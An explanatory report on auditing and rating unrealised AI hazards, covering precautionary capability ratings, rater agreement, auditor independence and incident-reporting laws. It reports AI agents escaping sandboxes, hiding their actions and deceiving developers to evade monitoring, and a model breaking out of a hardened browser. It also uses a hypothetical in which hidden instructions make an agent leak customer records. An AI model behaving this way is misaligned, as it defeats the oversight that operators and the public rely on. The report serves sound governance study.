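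Readers quickly lose the distinction between a precaution and a finding. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's statement that it had no definitive evidence, but also quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, writing that the model "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity. A year earlier, a reader of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, wondered how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that the company treats as if it had. The safeguards are the same in both cases, but the difference matters a great deal to anyone who wants to know what the model can do.

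### What later evidence showed

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model, a conclusion it had reached the night before (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

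By 1 September OpenAI had found that Astra could achieve a perfect score on a public test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer ones. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took full control of a hardened operating system. OpenAI designated it Critical, the first model at that level, and released it two days later with protections that OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened.

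If OpenAI had waited for proof, it would have run Astra under weaker controls for another 25 days. But the precaution took time and computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as running the monitored models. Part of this burden came from the Hugging Face break-in, which had already made OpenAI tighten its controls.

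One confirmed suspicion supports the rule only modestly. OpenAI made both judgements itself, and a company that says "cannot rule out" only after a model has scored very well will often turn out to be right.

The biology ratings had a different follow-up, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn the main steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had internet access, and half also had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, with the safety filters off.

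Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with models did somewhat better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding compared with 55 per cent of those without, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. They struggled to assemble DNA, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

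The trial does not show that the 2025 ratings were false alarms. So few people finished that, if the AI models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting it. By the standard formula, detecting a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent would take about 320 people in each group. Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all the tasks in a statistical model, which they chose after seeing how low the completion rates were. They estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

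The trial is therefore decent evidence against a very large effect on the average novice, but much weaker evidence about the person the ratings were meant to guard against. OpenAI's experts had worried about a resourceful, persistent novice, whereas the trial's participants worked four hours a day, could not study at home and did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Hong and colleagues warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. Developers have also since replaced the models used in the trial.

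Even a small effect could justify safeguards if the loss is large enough. Suppose, for illustration, that without AI there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack by novices that costs $10 billion. For the core sequence of tasks, the researchers' model gives a 1.32-fold increase, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. If that ratio carried over to attacks, AI would add about $3.2 million a year to the expected loss. At the top of the interval it would add $13.5 million, and at the bottom it would reduce the expected loss. Whether safeguards are justified still depends on the $10 billion figure, which is invented.

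Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the model group would finish. They overestimated both how many novices would succeed and how much the models would help. Precautionary ratings rely heavily on expert judgements like these, so a rater should check how accurate similar judgements have been.

On balance, the biology ratings were reasonable when the companies made them. The trial should lower a rater's estimate of what the 2025 models added, but not to zero.

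### Objections to precaution

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, because acting and not acting both carry risks. Astra is a good example. If anyone can use its full abilities, attackers will use it to find flaws, but if nobody can, those flaws will remain for an attacker with some other tool to find. OpenAI accepts that its checks will sometimes stop legitimate work, including defensive security and tasks unrelated to security.

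Sunstein's argument succeeds against a rule based on the risks of only one option. It is much weaker against a rater who writes down the worst credible path for each option, including the safeguard, and compares them. Sunstein also accepted a narrower form of precaution for catastrophic risks whose probability nobody can estimate. A high rating by itself still lets the company choose among responses. For example, OpenAI chose to give Astra's full cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and later to more defenders.

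In its February 2000 communication on the precautionary principle, the European Commission asked that precautionary measures be proportionate to the chosen level of protection, treat similar cases alike, be consistent with earlier measures, be based on an examination of the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, and remain open to review as new data arrive. Anthropic's filters do fairly well on proportionality, because they initially blocked only a narrow range of information about biological weapons, and vetted users could obtain exemptions.

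Assuming the worst credible outcome can inflate ratings. Raters already have a reason to rate too high, because they may be blamed for a disaster if they underrate a hazard, whereas overrating it only costs somebody else money. If an auditor has 40 findings, can describe a credible path to a $10 million loss for 30 of them, and gives all 30 the top rating, the engineers still won't know which to fix first. Requiring auditors to write out the path removes some of these top ratings, though a skilled writer can find a path for almost any finding. It helps more to rank the remaining findings by the cost of the repair relative to the loss it prevents, so that cheap repairs that prevent large losses come first.

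Ratings can also inflate over time. OpenAI gave GPT-5's reasoning model the same treatment as ChatGPT agent before it, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*, and by February 2026 it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology "like other recent models". This is logical, since a successor is usually at least as capable. But a label that every new model inherits no longer helps anyone tell the models apart, and if the first rating was doubtful, every later model inherits it.

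Following the cost argument leads to alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop reacting to warnings that keep proving false. If a precaution is worth taking when the chance of a loss is 0.4 per cent, then for hazards at that threshold about 249 of every 250 precautions will guard against a loss that never comes. Staff will learn to ignore the warnings even though each precaution was justified.

Precautionary ratings are best turned into safeguards that need nobody's attention, such as a sandbox, which works as well on its 250th day as on its first. Where people do have to respond, someone must keep the number of alarms small. At OpenAI, automatic detectors that are cheap to run pass suspicious activity to more thorough ones, and only the most serious alerts page staff. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is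 precautionary because it treats an unresolved alert as real, and it is bearable only if such alerts are rare.

### How to lower a precautionary rating

Developers have written far more about raising these ratings than about lowering them. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it might return Opus 4 to the lower level of protection if it determined that the model was below the threshold, but it did not say what evidence it would need or set a date. The European Commission's tests likewise call for review when new data arrive but set no deadline. A rater therefore has to specify what evidence would count, who must produce and judge it, and when.

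The evidence should show that a named step in the path to harm can no longer happen. In the agent case, six more months without a leak would not show this, but removing the database key would, once somebody has checked that the agent cannot reach another one.

When the step in doubt is a model's ability, the tests that raised the rating can also lower it. Under OpenAI's method, a model that fails any one of the three cyber tests does not qualify as High. Relying on a failed test is safe only if the testers tried hard to make the model succeed. When judging whether a model has crossed a threshold, OpenAI counts a refusal to answer as a success, so that it doesn't mistake reluctance for inability. Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems in tests that tempted it to do so, but OpenAI kept the Critical designation because what a model can do for an attacker doesn't depend on what it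 does unprompted.

Before a trial with people, the rater should decide what result would lower the rating. For example, the rule might be that the rating falls if the upper limit for the increase in novices' success is below 1.5. The trial by Hong and colleagues, with an upper limit of 2.62, would not have met that requirement. Without such a rule, each side will cite whichever figure supports its view, the 5.2 per cent or the 2.62.

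The company that pays for the safeguard should not be the only judge. Ziosi and colleagues report that in many supposedly external audits the developer chooses and pays the assessor, defines the scope and may be able to block publication. The novice trial is a better example. Its researchers registered their main outcome in advance, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. The funders, one of them an industry body, could comment on the design but had no authority over it.

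Outsiders also need to see the reasons for lowering a rating. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their safety commitments without a record of changes or a clear justification, so outsiders could not tell whether a change was a sensible correction or a retreat. A lowered rating should come with the old rating, the evidence for the change, the name of the decision-maker, and the step in the path to harm that no longer holds.

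The review date should depend on how long the evidence takes to gather. OpenAI needed 25 days to settle Astra's status with tests that mostly run on computers. The novice trial began in late June 2025 and its results appeared almost eight months later. By then, the companies had moved on to newer models. A month is a reasonable first deadline for a question that raters can answer with software. For a question that needs laboratory work, the rater might allow a year and reconsider the rating whenever a new model comes out.

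Somebody also has to decide in advance what happens to the rating if the date passes without new evidence. If the owner of the system could have run the test, the rating should stay, because otherwise the owner could lower it by waiting. If only the auditor or the regulator could have run it, the rating should lapse unless they renew it and give their reasons, because otherwise the owner would keep the rating only because somebody else didn't run the test.

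## How does an auditor write up a rating, and do raters agree?

Someone who reviews a precautionary rating a month later needs to know what the auditor saw, what the auditor assumed and which numbers were guesses, and can't learn any of this from the word "High" alone.

The US Government Accountability Office's standards for auditing public bodies divide a finding into four elements. The criteria are the requirements that apply, and the condition is what the auditor found. The cause is the reason the condition falls short of the requirements, and the effect is the harm that has followed or could follow. When a hazard has not yet caused harm, the auditor has to explain how it could.

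A repair often has to address the cause of a problem to last. Suppose the developers in the agent case had switched off a sandbox because it broke their testing tools. If the company just restores it, they will switch it off again, so the auditor's finding should recommend a sandbox that works with the tools.

Auditors should record severity, likelihood and confidence in the evidence separately. If they mix confidence into the rating, thin evidence may lead one auditor to lower a hazard from High to Medium and another to raise a hazard from Medium to High. To prevent a similar confusion, the US intelligence community's directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, forbids analysts to state their level of confidence and the likelihood of an event in the same sentence, since a reader may take "high confidence" to mean that the event is likely.

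An auditor can also be more confident about one part of a finding than another. In the cluster case, the auditor can be almost certain that there is no job log and still know very little about how often people misuse the machines.

### How financial auditors rate a weakness that has cost nothing

Financial auditors already rate weaknesses that have not led to any error. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the standard, AS 2201, for auditing American companies' controls over their financial reports. Under this standard, the severity of a weak control depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail to prevent or detect a misstatement, and on how large the misstatement could be, not on whether the accounts already contain one. If the misstatement could be material, meaning important enough to matter to a reasonable investor, the company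 has a material weakness and the auditor must give an adverse opinion on its controls.

Suppose one clerk can both add new suppliers and approve payments to them, and $40 million a year passes through the account. Even if every payment so far has been honest, the auditor asks whether false payments could get through, and treats the $40 million as exposed when judging how large the error could be. A manager who checks every payment above $1 million could catch a large false payment, but would miss a long series of $50,000 ones. Under AS 2201, a compensating control such as this check counts only if it is precise enough to catch a material misstatement.

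Much of this carries over to AI. The auditor in the agent case can start from the 200,000 records that the key opens, as the accountant starts from the $40 million. In the cluster case, daily firewall totals are an imprecise control because they could miss a slow theft. Under AS 2201, auditors also consider weaknesses together when they affect the same account, which would stop a company from treating the missing sandbox and the stored database key as two minor matters. They can also judge that a misstatement is reasonably possible without estimating a percentage.

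The probability test works less well for AI. In accounting, a reasonable possibility is anything more than remote, and an accountant might call a 1 in 200 chance remote. The leak of customer records, with a 1 in 200 chance a year and a loss of $20 million, could then fall below the threshold. A test for AI needs a lower probability threshold for worse outcomes, just as the NRC's threshold is ten times lower for a large radioactive release than for core damage.

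Even with the rule, auditors and managers may not call a weakness material until the error has come to light, when doing so is much easier. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) studied companies that had to correct their published accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had reported those weaknesses while the accounts were still wrong.

### What would be material in AI?

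Accountants often begin with 5 per cent of pre-tax profit as a rough test of materiality and then adjust for circumstances, such as whether an error hides a loss. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $100 million, they would start at $5 million. This works because the report is written for investors and most errors can be expressed in dollars.

Nobody has an equivalent figure for AI. Stolen weights, leaked medical records and an agent's attack on a stranger's server can't be measured in a common unit, and much of the harm falls on people who own no shares in the company. A percentage of profit would also let a more profitable company treat a larger leak as immaterial.

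Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that auditors face a more basic problem. AI companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an outsider could verify or falsify, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. She worries that people are discussing audits that the science can't yet support.

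Her objection is strong for a claim such as "this model would not resist being shut down", but much weaker for the two invented cases, because an auditor needs no theory of the model's goals to check whether a sandbox exists or who can load the weights. The difficulty returns if the company argues that it needs no sandbox because its model is trustworthy.

A short list of outcomes, agreed before the audit starts, is a workable substitute for materiality. The list for the agent case might include the loss of more than 1,000 customers' records, the deletion of data that staff cannot restore, and any unauthorised action on an outsider's system. A weakness would then be material if it leaves a credible path to an outcome on the list. The company should not write the list alone, because it would have a reason to leave out harm to outsiders.

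### Four levels of assurance

How confident a reader can be in a finding depends partly on how the auditor obtained the evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. An audit needs more access as its scope and level increase, which may include access to the model's internals, training processes, computing power allocation, governance records and staff interviews. The last column of the table illustrates what each level might mean in the agent case.

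| Level | Recommended use | Basis for the conclusions | Agent case |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Baseline for all frontier developers, and the peak of current practice | Mostly what the company provides, usually about one system | The auditor reads the settings and access lists that the company hands over |
| AAL-2 | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of the whole company | The auditor chooses which machines to inspect and interviews the developers |
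| AAL-3 | Not yet feasible | Fewer assumptions, and the full range of relevant systems and processes | The auditor collects command records from every machine directly |
| AAL-4 | Not yet feasible | Enough evidence to rule out deception that would materially change the result | The auditor also establishes that nobody altered the records or hid another agent |

A level describes the strength of the audit, not the safety of the company, so an audit at either AAL-1 or AAL-2 can find a serious hazard or nothing wrong. Brundage and colleagues want every report to state the audit's level, scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations. They would also let the company correct factual errors before publication, but not influence the conclusions.

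### Auditors inside the company

Internal auditors work for the company but report to its board, not to the managers whose work they check. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) divides what these auditors could examine into three levels. At the model level, they would check, for example, whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect what the model can do. At the system level, they would examine access controls, logs and the protection of model weights. At the governance level, they would look at who can approve a release or override a safeguard.

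Audits of models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, delay releases and go out of date fastest as people find new ways around the safeguards. The findings of system audits stay current for longer, and ordinary IT auditors already have most of the necessary skills. Both invented cases belong mainly at the system level. A company doesn't need a machine learning specialist to discover that its cluster keeps no log, so it has little excuse for not knowing.

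Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that, at the end of 2025, outside assurance of AI developers covered company-wide governance and organisational controls. Internal auditors could cover some of this because they can see sensitive information without it leaving the company. A company could employ all the auditors itself, contract the work out, or appoint an internal chief auditor who brings in specialists. The last option seems the most practical, but the company would still pay the chief auditor's salary, and if its founders run the company, the board may offer the auditor little protection.

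### Does the record understate the risk?

In 2025, Gomez and colleagues noted that outside assessors mostly tested particular model abilities and safeguards, and largely left out risks from a company's internal use of unreleased models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot, run from 16 February to 16 March 2026, that assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, in some cases by escaping from sandboxes or hiding what they had done.

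Forty-four incidents without a catastrophe could be reassuring or alarming, so METR's method of October 2026 includes checking whether the observed record of misbehaviour understates the risk. It might if some events went undetected, or if an agent stopped only because it had no opportunity to go further. The Decoder reports that METR had already wanted incident investigators to ask whether an agent would have behaved worse in different circumstances, and to trace the behaviour back to the training that produced it. Outsiders would need to run the models involved and examine the training data to answer such questions, and most have had far less access than that.

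Rerunning the model lets an investigator estimate how often blocked attempts would have led to harm. Suppose the company in the agent case installs a sandbox, which blocks eight attempts by the agent to read a key. An investigator reruns each session 25 times from just before the attempt, in a copy of the environment where the key is readable and opens a fake database. If the agent copies out the fake records in 30 of the 200 reruns, or 15 per cent, the eight blocked attempts would have caused about one leak on average without the sandbox. The estimate is rough because the reruns start from only eight situations and the agent may notice that the database is fake.

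### Two sample findings

The findings below are illustrations, and the companies, requirements, causes and inspections in them are invented. Severity and rating come from the military matrix, with likelihoods measured per year.

| | Sample finding 1: the agent case | Sample finding 2: the cluster case |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Company policy bars programs that read untrusted text from holding keys to customer data | Company policy requires a record of every use of model weights |
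| Condition | 60 developers run an agent with a shell, open internet access and a key to the live database, without a sandbox or approval step | 150 accounts can start jobs that load the weights, and the cluster has kept no job records for eight months |
| Cause | The security team checks servers but not developers' machines | Staff switched logging off when storage ran short, and nobody had the task of switching it on again |
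| Worst credible outcome | Hidden instructions lead the agent to send out all 200,000 customer records, at a cost of $20 million | Someone copies weights that cost over $10 million to develop and that nobody can recall |
| Severity | Catastrophic | Catastrophic |
| Likelihood | 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 20 a year | 1 in 670 to 1 in 7 a year |
| Exposure evidence | 3,000 sessions in six months. Nobody has checked whether the agent ever followed hidden instructions | 150 accounts, and a test found no way in from the internet. Number of jobs unknown |
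| Remaining barriers | The model's own resistance to hidden instructions. Backups help against deletion but not against a leak | Account passwords. Firewall totals may reveal a large transfer afterwards |
| Confidence | High in the condition, which the auditor saw on 15 machines chosen at random. Low in the likelihood | High in the condition. Low in the likelihood, and very low in any claim that nobody has taken the weights |
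| Rating | High, as a precaution. The bottom of the range would give Serious | High throughout the range |
| Deadline | Remove the key within two working days and build a sandbox within 30 days | Preserve storage and firewall records today, limit access to the weights within three days, and start a job log within two weeks |
| What would change the rating | Lower it once a tester confirms that the agent can reach no key to customer data. Reassess after a new key, a new model version or a month with over 600 sessions | Lower it once the weights are on a separate system. Treat any unexplained reading of the weights as a possible theft |

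Both hazards are rated High, but the deadlines also depend on the repair. Removing a key is quick and inexpensive, so the company has no good reason to wait 30 days for the sandbox before doing it. In the cluster case, the most urgent step is to save the existing storage and firewall records, although this doesn't reduce the hazard. Storage systems and firewalls often overwrite old records, so each day of delay may destroy evidence of whether a theft has already happened.

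A reader who disagrees with an estimate can see which conclusions would change. For example, someone who puts the chance of a leak at 1 in 2,000 would rate the agent Serious instead of High but would still want the key removed.

Real developers produce comparable entries. According to the commentator thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report includes an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources.

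### How often raters agree

The best evidence on consistency comes from software security, where thousands of people score flaws with CVSS, the scale from 0 to 10. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) asked 196 CVSS users to assess common types of flaw. The users disagreed on some parts of the score even for the top three types on a well-known list of the most dangerous weaknesses. In a follow-up, 59 users assessed the same flaws again, and 68 per cent gave severity ratings that differed from their earlier ones.

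With 59 people, the 95 per cent interval around that figure is about 55 to 78 per cent. The volunteers were not a random sample of security staff, and they probably had less time and information than they would at work. Even so, people who cannot reproduce their own ratings are unlikely to agree closely with one another.

Small disagreements between raters can change a rating because the score depends on a few choices. In version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw that gives an attacker on the internet full control of a server scores 9.8, which is Critical. If the rater decides that a user first has to click on something, the score drops to 8.8, which is High.

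Raters also disagree outside surveys. In 2023 the security company VulnCheck examined about 25,000 flaws in the US government's vulnerability database that had two CVSS scores, one from government analysts and one from another source, usually the product's maker. More than half of the pairs conflicted. Makers have a reason to play down their own flaws, but they know their products better, so the conflicts don't show which side was right.

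Raters also disagree when they use risk matrices. In *Further Thoughts on the Utility of Risk Matrices*, Ball and Watt (2013) had people rate hazards of public leisure activities and found that different assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings. Ratings still varied widely after long reflection and learning. Ball and Watt traced much of this variation to differences in people's beliefs and worldviews, which clearer instructions would not remove.

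Simple percentages of agreement can flatter raters. Suppose two auditors each rate 80 out of 100 findings High and agree on 80 of the 100. If each had handed out the same number of High ratings at random, they would still have agreed on about 68, because (0.8 × 0.8) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.68. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

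A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so these auditors agree much less than "80 per cent" suggests. Precautionary ratings make the problem worse, because the more often auditors choose High, the more often they will agree by chance.

There seems to be no comparable study of AI findings in which several auditors independently rate the same unrealised hazards from the same evidence. In a few cases, an outsider has reviewed a developer's rating. Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR (2026) judged that the company's report did not adequately support this conclusion. In its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report (August 2026)* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models as of mid-July were low, but found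 it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

These reviews are weak evidence of how often independent auditors would agree, because METR read Anthropic's argument before forming its own view, which tends to bring the second rating closer to the first. The August review also shows that one overall label is too coarse, since the two organisations agreed about the present danger but could still disagree about whether a threshold had been crossed.

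A proper study of rater agreement would be fairly cheap. Researchers could give ten auditors the same evidence on 30 findings and have them independently record severity, likelihood and confidence. If the auditors agreed on severity but differed a hundredfold on likelihood, better data would help more than a better risk matrix. High agreement would not prove that the auditors were right, since ten people who had learned the same mistaken rule would apply it consistently.

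Until someone runs such a study, two auditors should rate each serious finding separately before they discuss it. If their ratings differ, the report should give both ratings and explain why they differ, because an average would hide the disagreement from the people who have to decide.

### Who may audit

Governments have started to decide who counts as an AI auditor, in some places before deciding what makes an audit good. Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* describes two laws that California's governor signed in September 2026. One sets standards for independent verification organisations, which would employ AI evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. The governor also asked a group of experts to recommend by November whether the state should set standards for an adequate audit and whether it should require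 evaluators inside the companies that build the most powerful systems.

Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. A yearly cycle suits governance and other things that change slowly. But Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so about three could appear between audits. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews after major events and automatic monitoring of the parts that change fastest.

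Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large developers signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 that commits them to using independent external auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders see, which risks they investigate and what reaches the public.

An analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment only to comply with the law. Voluntary audits can be more thorough if a company wants to know what they find, but a company with something to hide is the least likely to volunteer.

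### When the audited company pays

An auditor who depends on a client for future work has a reason to be lenient. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the new laws, says evaluators have told her they must be careful because they want the companies to let them back in. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists compares this with the market for bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could in effect shop for the rating they wanted. She suggests that companies and governments pay into a common fund to hire evaluators, an idea Anthropic has also endorsed.

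It is hard to separate evaluators from the companies they assess. Anthropic, for example, will pay the consultancy Accenture directly as an embedded evaluator, one that works inside the company, and the two firms already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reports. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard. METR comes closer because it relies on donations, but AI companies have given it access and free use of their models, and an evaluator that takes no money can still fear losing access.

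Control over publication matters as much as payment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could veto their review or redact any part of it, and that they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic made no redactions and the conclusions did not change, but readers of published reviews cannot tell how many others were vetoed. If 10 of 20 reviews were critical and a company blocked 5 of those, only 5 of the 15 published reviews would be critical.

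The terms have since improved. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic has given six METR researchers nearly the same access as its own staff, except to customers' data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance but cannot veto publication, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need the company's approval to publish.

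OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. The commentator thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. Apollo's terms let OpenAI ask for redactions of confidential information, but not of findings merely because they are unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say so if OpenAI refuses.

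That condition could weaken the part of a finding that explains the cause. Suppose an engineer tells the cluster's auditor that managers knew for months that the log was off. The auditor could publish that the log was off, but couldn't publish that managers knew unless an email or ticket confirmed it or the company attested to it.

Auditors also need oversight. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose waiting periods for people who move between AI companies and audit firms. The body could periodically give different firms the same evidence and compare their ratings. It would need to identify a firm whose ratings were always the most lenient early, because companies looking for an easy auditor would probably find that firm quickly.

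## Which hazards must be reported or acted on before anyone is harmed?

Both sample findings are rated High, but neither would by itself trigger an incident report under the AI laws now in force. Those laws mostly require a report only after somebody has been hurt or something valuable has been damaged. California's law also requires a report for one kind of event that hurts nobody but shows that a catastrophe has become more likely. The EU has written duties that a dangerous condition alone would trigger, but has postponed them until December 2027.

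### The EU AI Act

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one in which an AI system has led to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, normally has 15 days to report one to a national authority. The limit is 10 days for a death and two days for disruption of critical infrastructure.

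The Act also contains reporting duties that don't depend on harm. A provider that learns that its high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. A deployer with reason to suspect such a risk must stop using the system and report it. These duties would cover many hazards that haven't yet caused harm, but amendments have delayed the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, and until 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Even then, the duties wouldn't cover the agent case, because the Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include writing software.

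Since August 2025, separate rules have applied to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act treats as posing a systemic risk. These developers must assess and reduce such risks, protect their models against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The reporting duty applies only once harm has occurred, but developers must assess risks and protect their models even if no one has been harmed.

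A voluntary Code of Practice sets out the details. Its signatories include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI but not Meta (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The code gives them five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights. If the owner of the cluster were a signatory, it would therefore probably have to report a theft before anyone had misused the stolen copy, but it would not have to report the missing job log.

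Regulators can act before an incident occurs. If a national authority has good reason to think an AI system presents a risk, it can examine the system and order the company to fix or withdraw it. For general-purpose models, the AI Office can demand documents and, if these are insufficient, evaluate the model, as Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. If the evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require safeguards or restrict the model's sale. The Commission gained these powers only on 2 August 2026, a year after the developers' duties began.

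A regulator also has to learn that a hazard exists. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes an AI Office channel through which people who work with providers of general-purpose AI models can report anonymously. An engineer on the cluster could use it to report the missing log if the company provides such a model in the EU. The developers in the agent case probably could not, because their employer only uses another company's model.

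### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. Developers of frontier models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and harm such as death or injury results;
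- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) identify SB 53's rule on deception as the only incident trigger in either that law or the AI Act that doesn't require confirmed harm. The rule doesn't cover deception during a test designed to provoke it.

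The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The 24-hour rule only shortens the deadline for incidents that already qualify. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. This is the closest California comes to requiring reports about hazards, but a company that never assessed its unlogged cluster would not have to include it in a summary.

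New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), both shorten the deadline to 72 hours but use essentially the same definition, which no escape by AI agents has clearly met so far.

New York nearly had a broader rule. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 covered events such as a model acting without a user's request or a critical failure of the developer's controls, if they provided demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. A model's escape from a test environment could have met that standard even if it hurt no one. Legislators later replaced this wording with a definition close to California's.

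### The federal practices for "super intelligence"

No US federal law clearly requires companies to report such escapes. On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. The practices aren't limited to machines cleverer than people, although their title uses the term "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov, an executive order tells federal agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence".

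The National Law Review sets out the two main definitions. In a control incident, an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. A control near miss is an event that didn't become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Neither definition requires harm, so an event that the OECD would class as a hazard can be a control incident.

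An action doesn't count as uninstructed if an attacker caused it, for example by hiding instructions in a web page. The worst credible outcome in the agent case would therefore count as an ordinary cybersecurity incident, not a control incident. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at a security company, calls this exclusion a blind spot. It also points out that the document's named audience doesn't include the organisations whose systems agents have broken into.

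Several of the practices apply before anything has gone wrong. Organisations should assess the risk before they start a training run or test, and begin only when their leaders are satisfied with it. They should also bring in independent auditors and prepare a way to score severity. The agencies warn that an agent could keep operating beyond its owner's control by copying model weights or running unmonitored inference (using a model with nobody watching). The cluster in the cluster case would make both easier.

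| What the company knows | Incident report under AI laws | Federal practices |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has no sandbox | Not required | Assess the risk before running the agent |
| The agent, uninstructed, tries to wipe the database, but the password has expired | Not required | Control near miss |
| Hidden instructions make the agent leak 200,000 records | Not required of the company, although data protection laws may apply | Cybersecurity incident |
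| The cluster has no job log | Not required | Keep tamper-resistant logs |
| A person has stolen weights from the cluster | Probably required of a signatory to the EU code; in California, only if harm follows | Cybersecurity incident |

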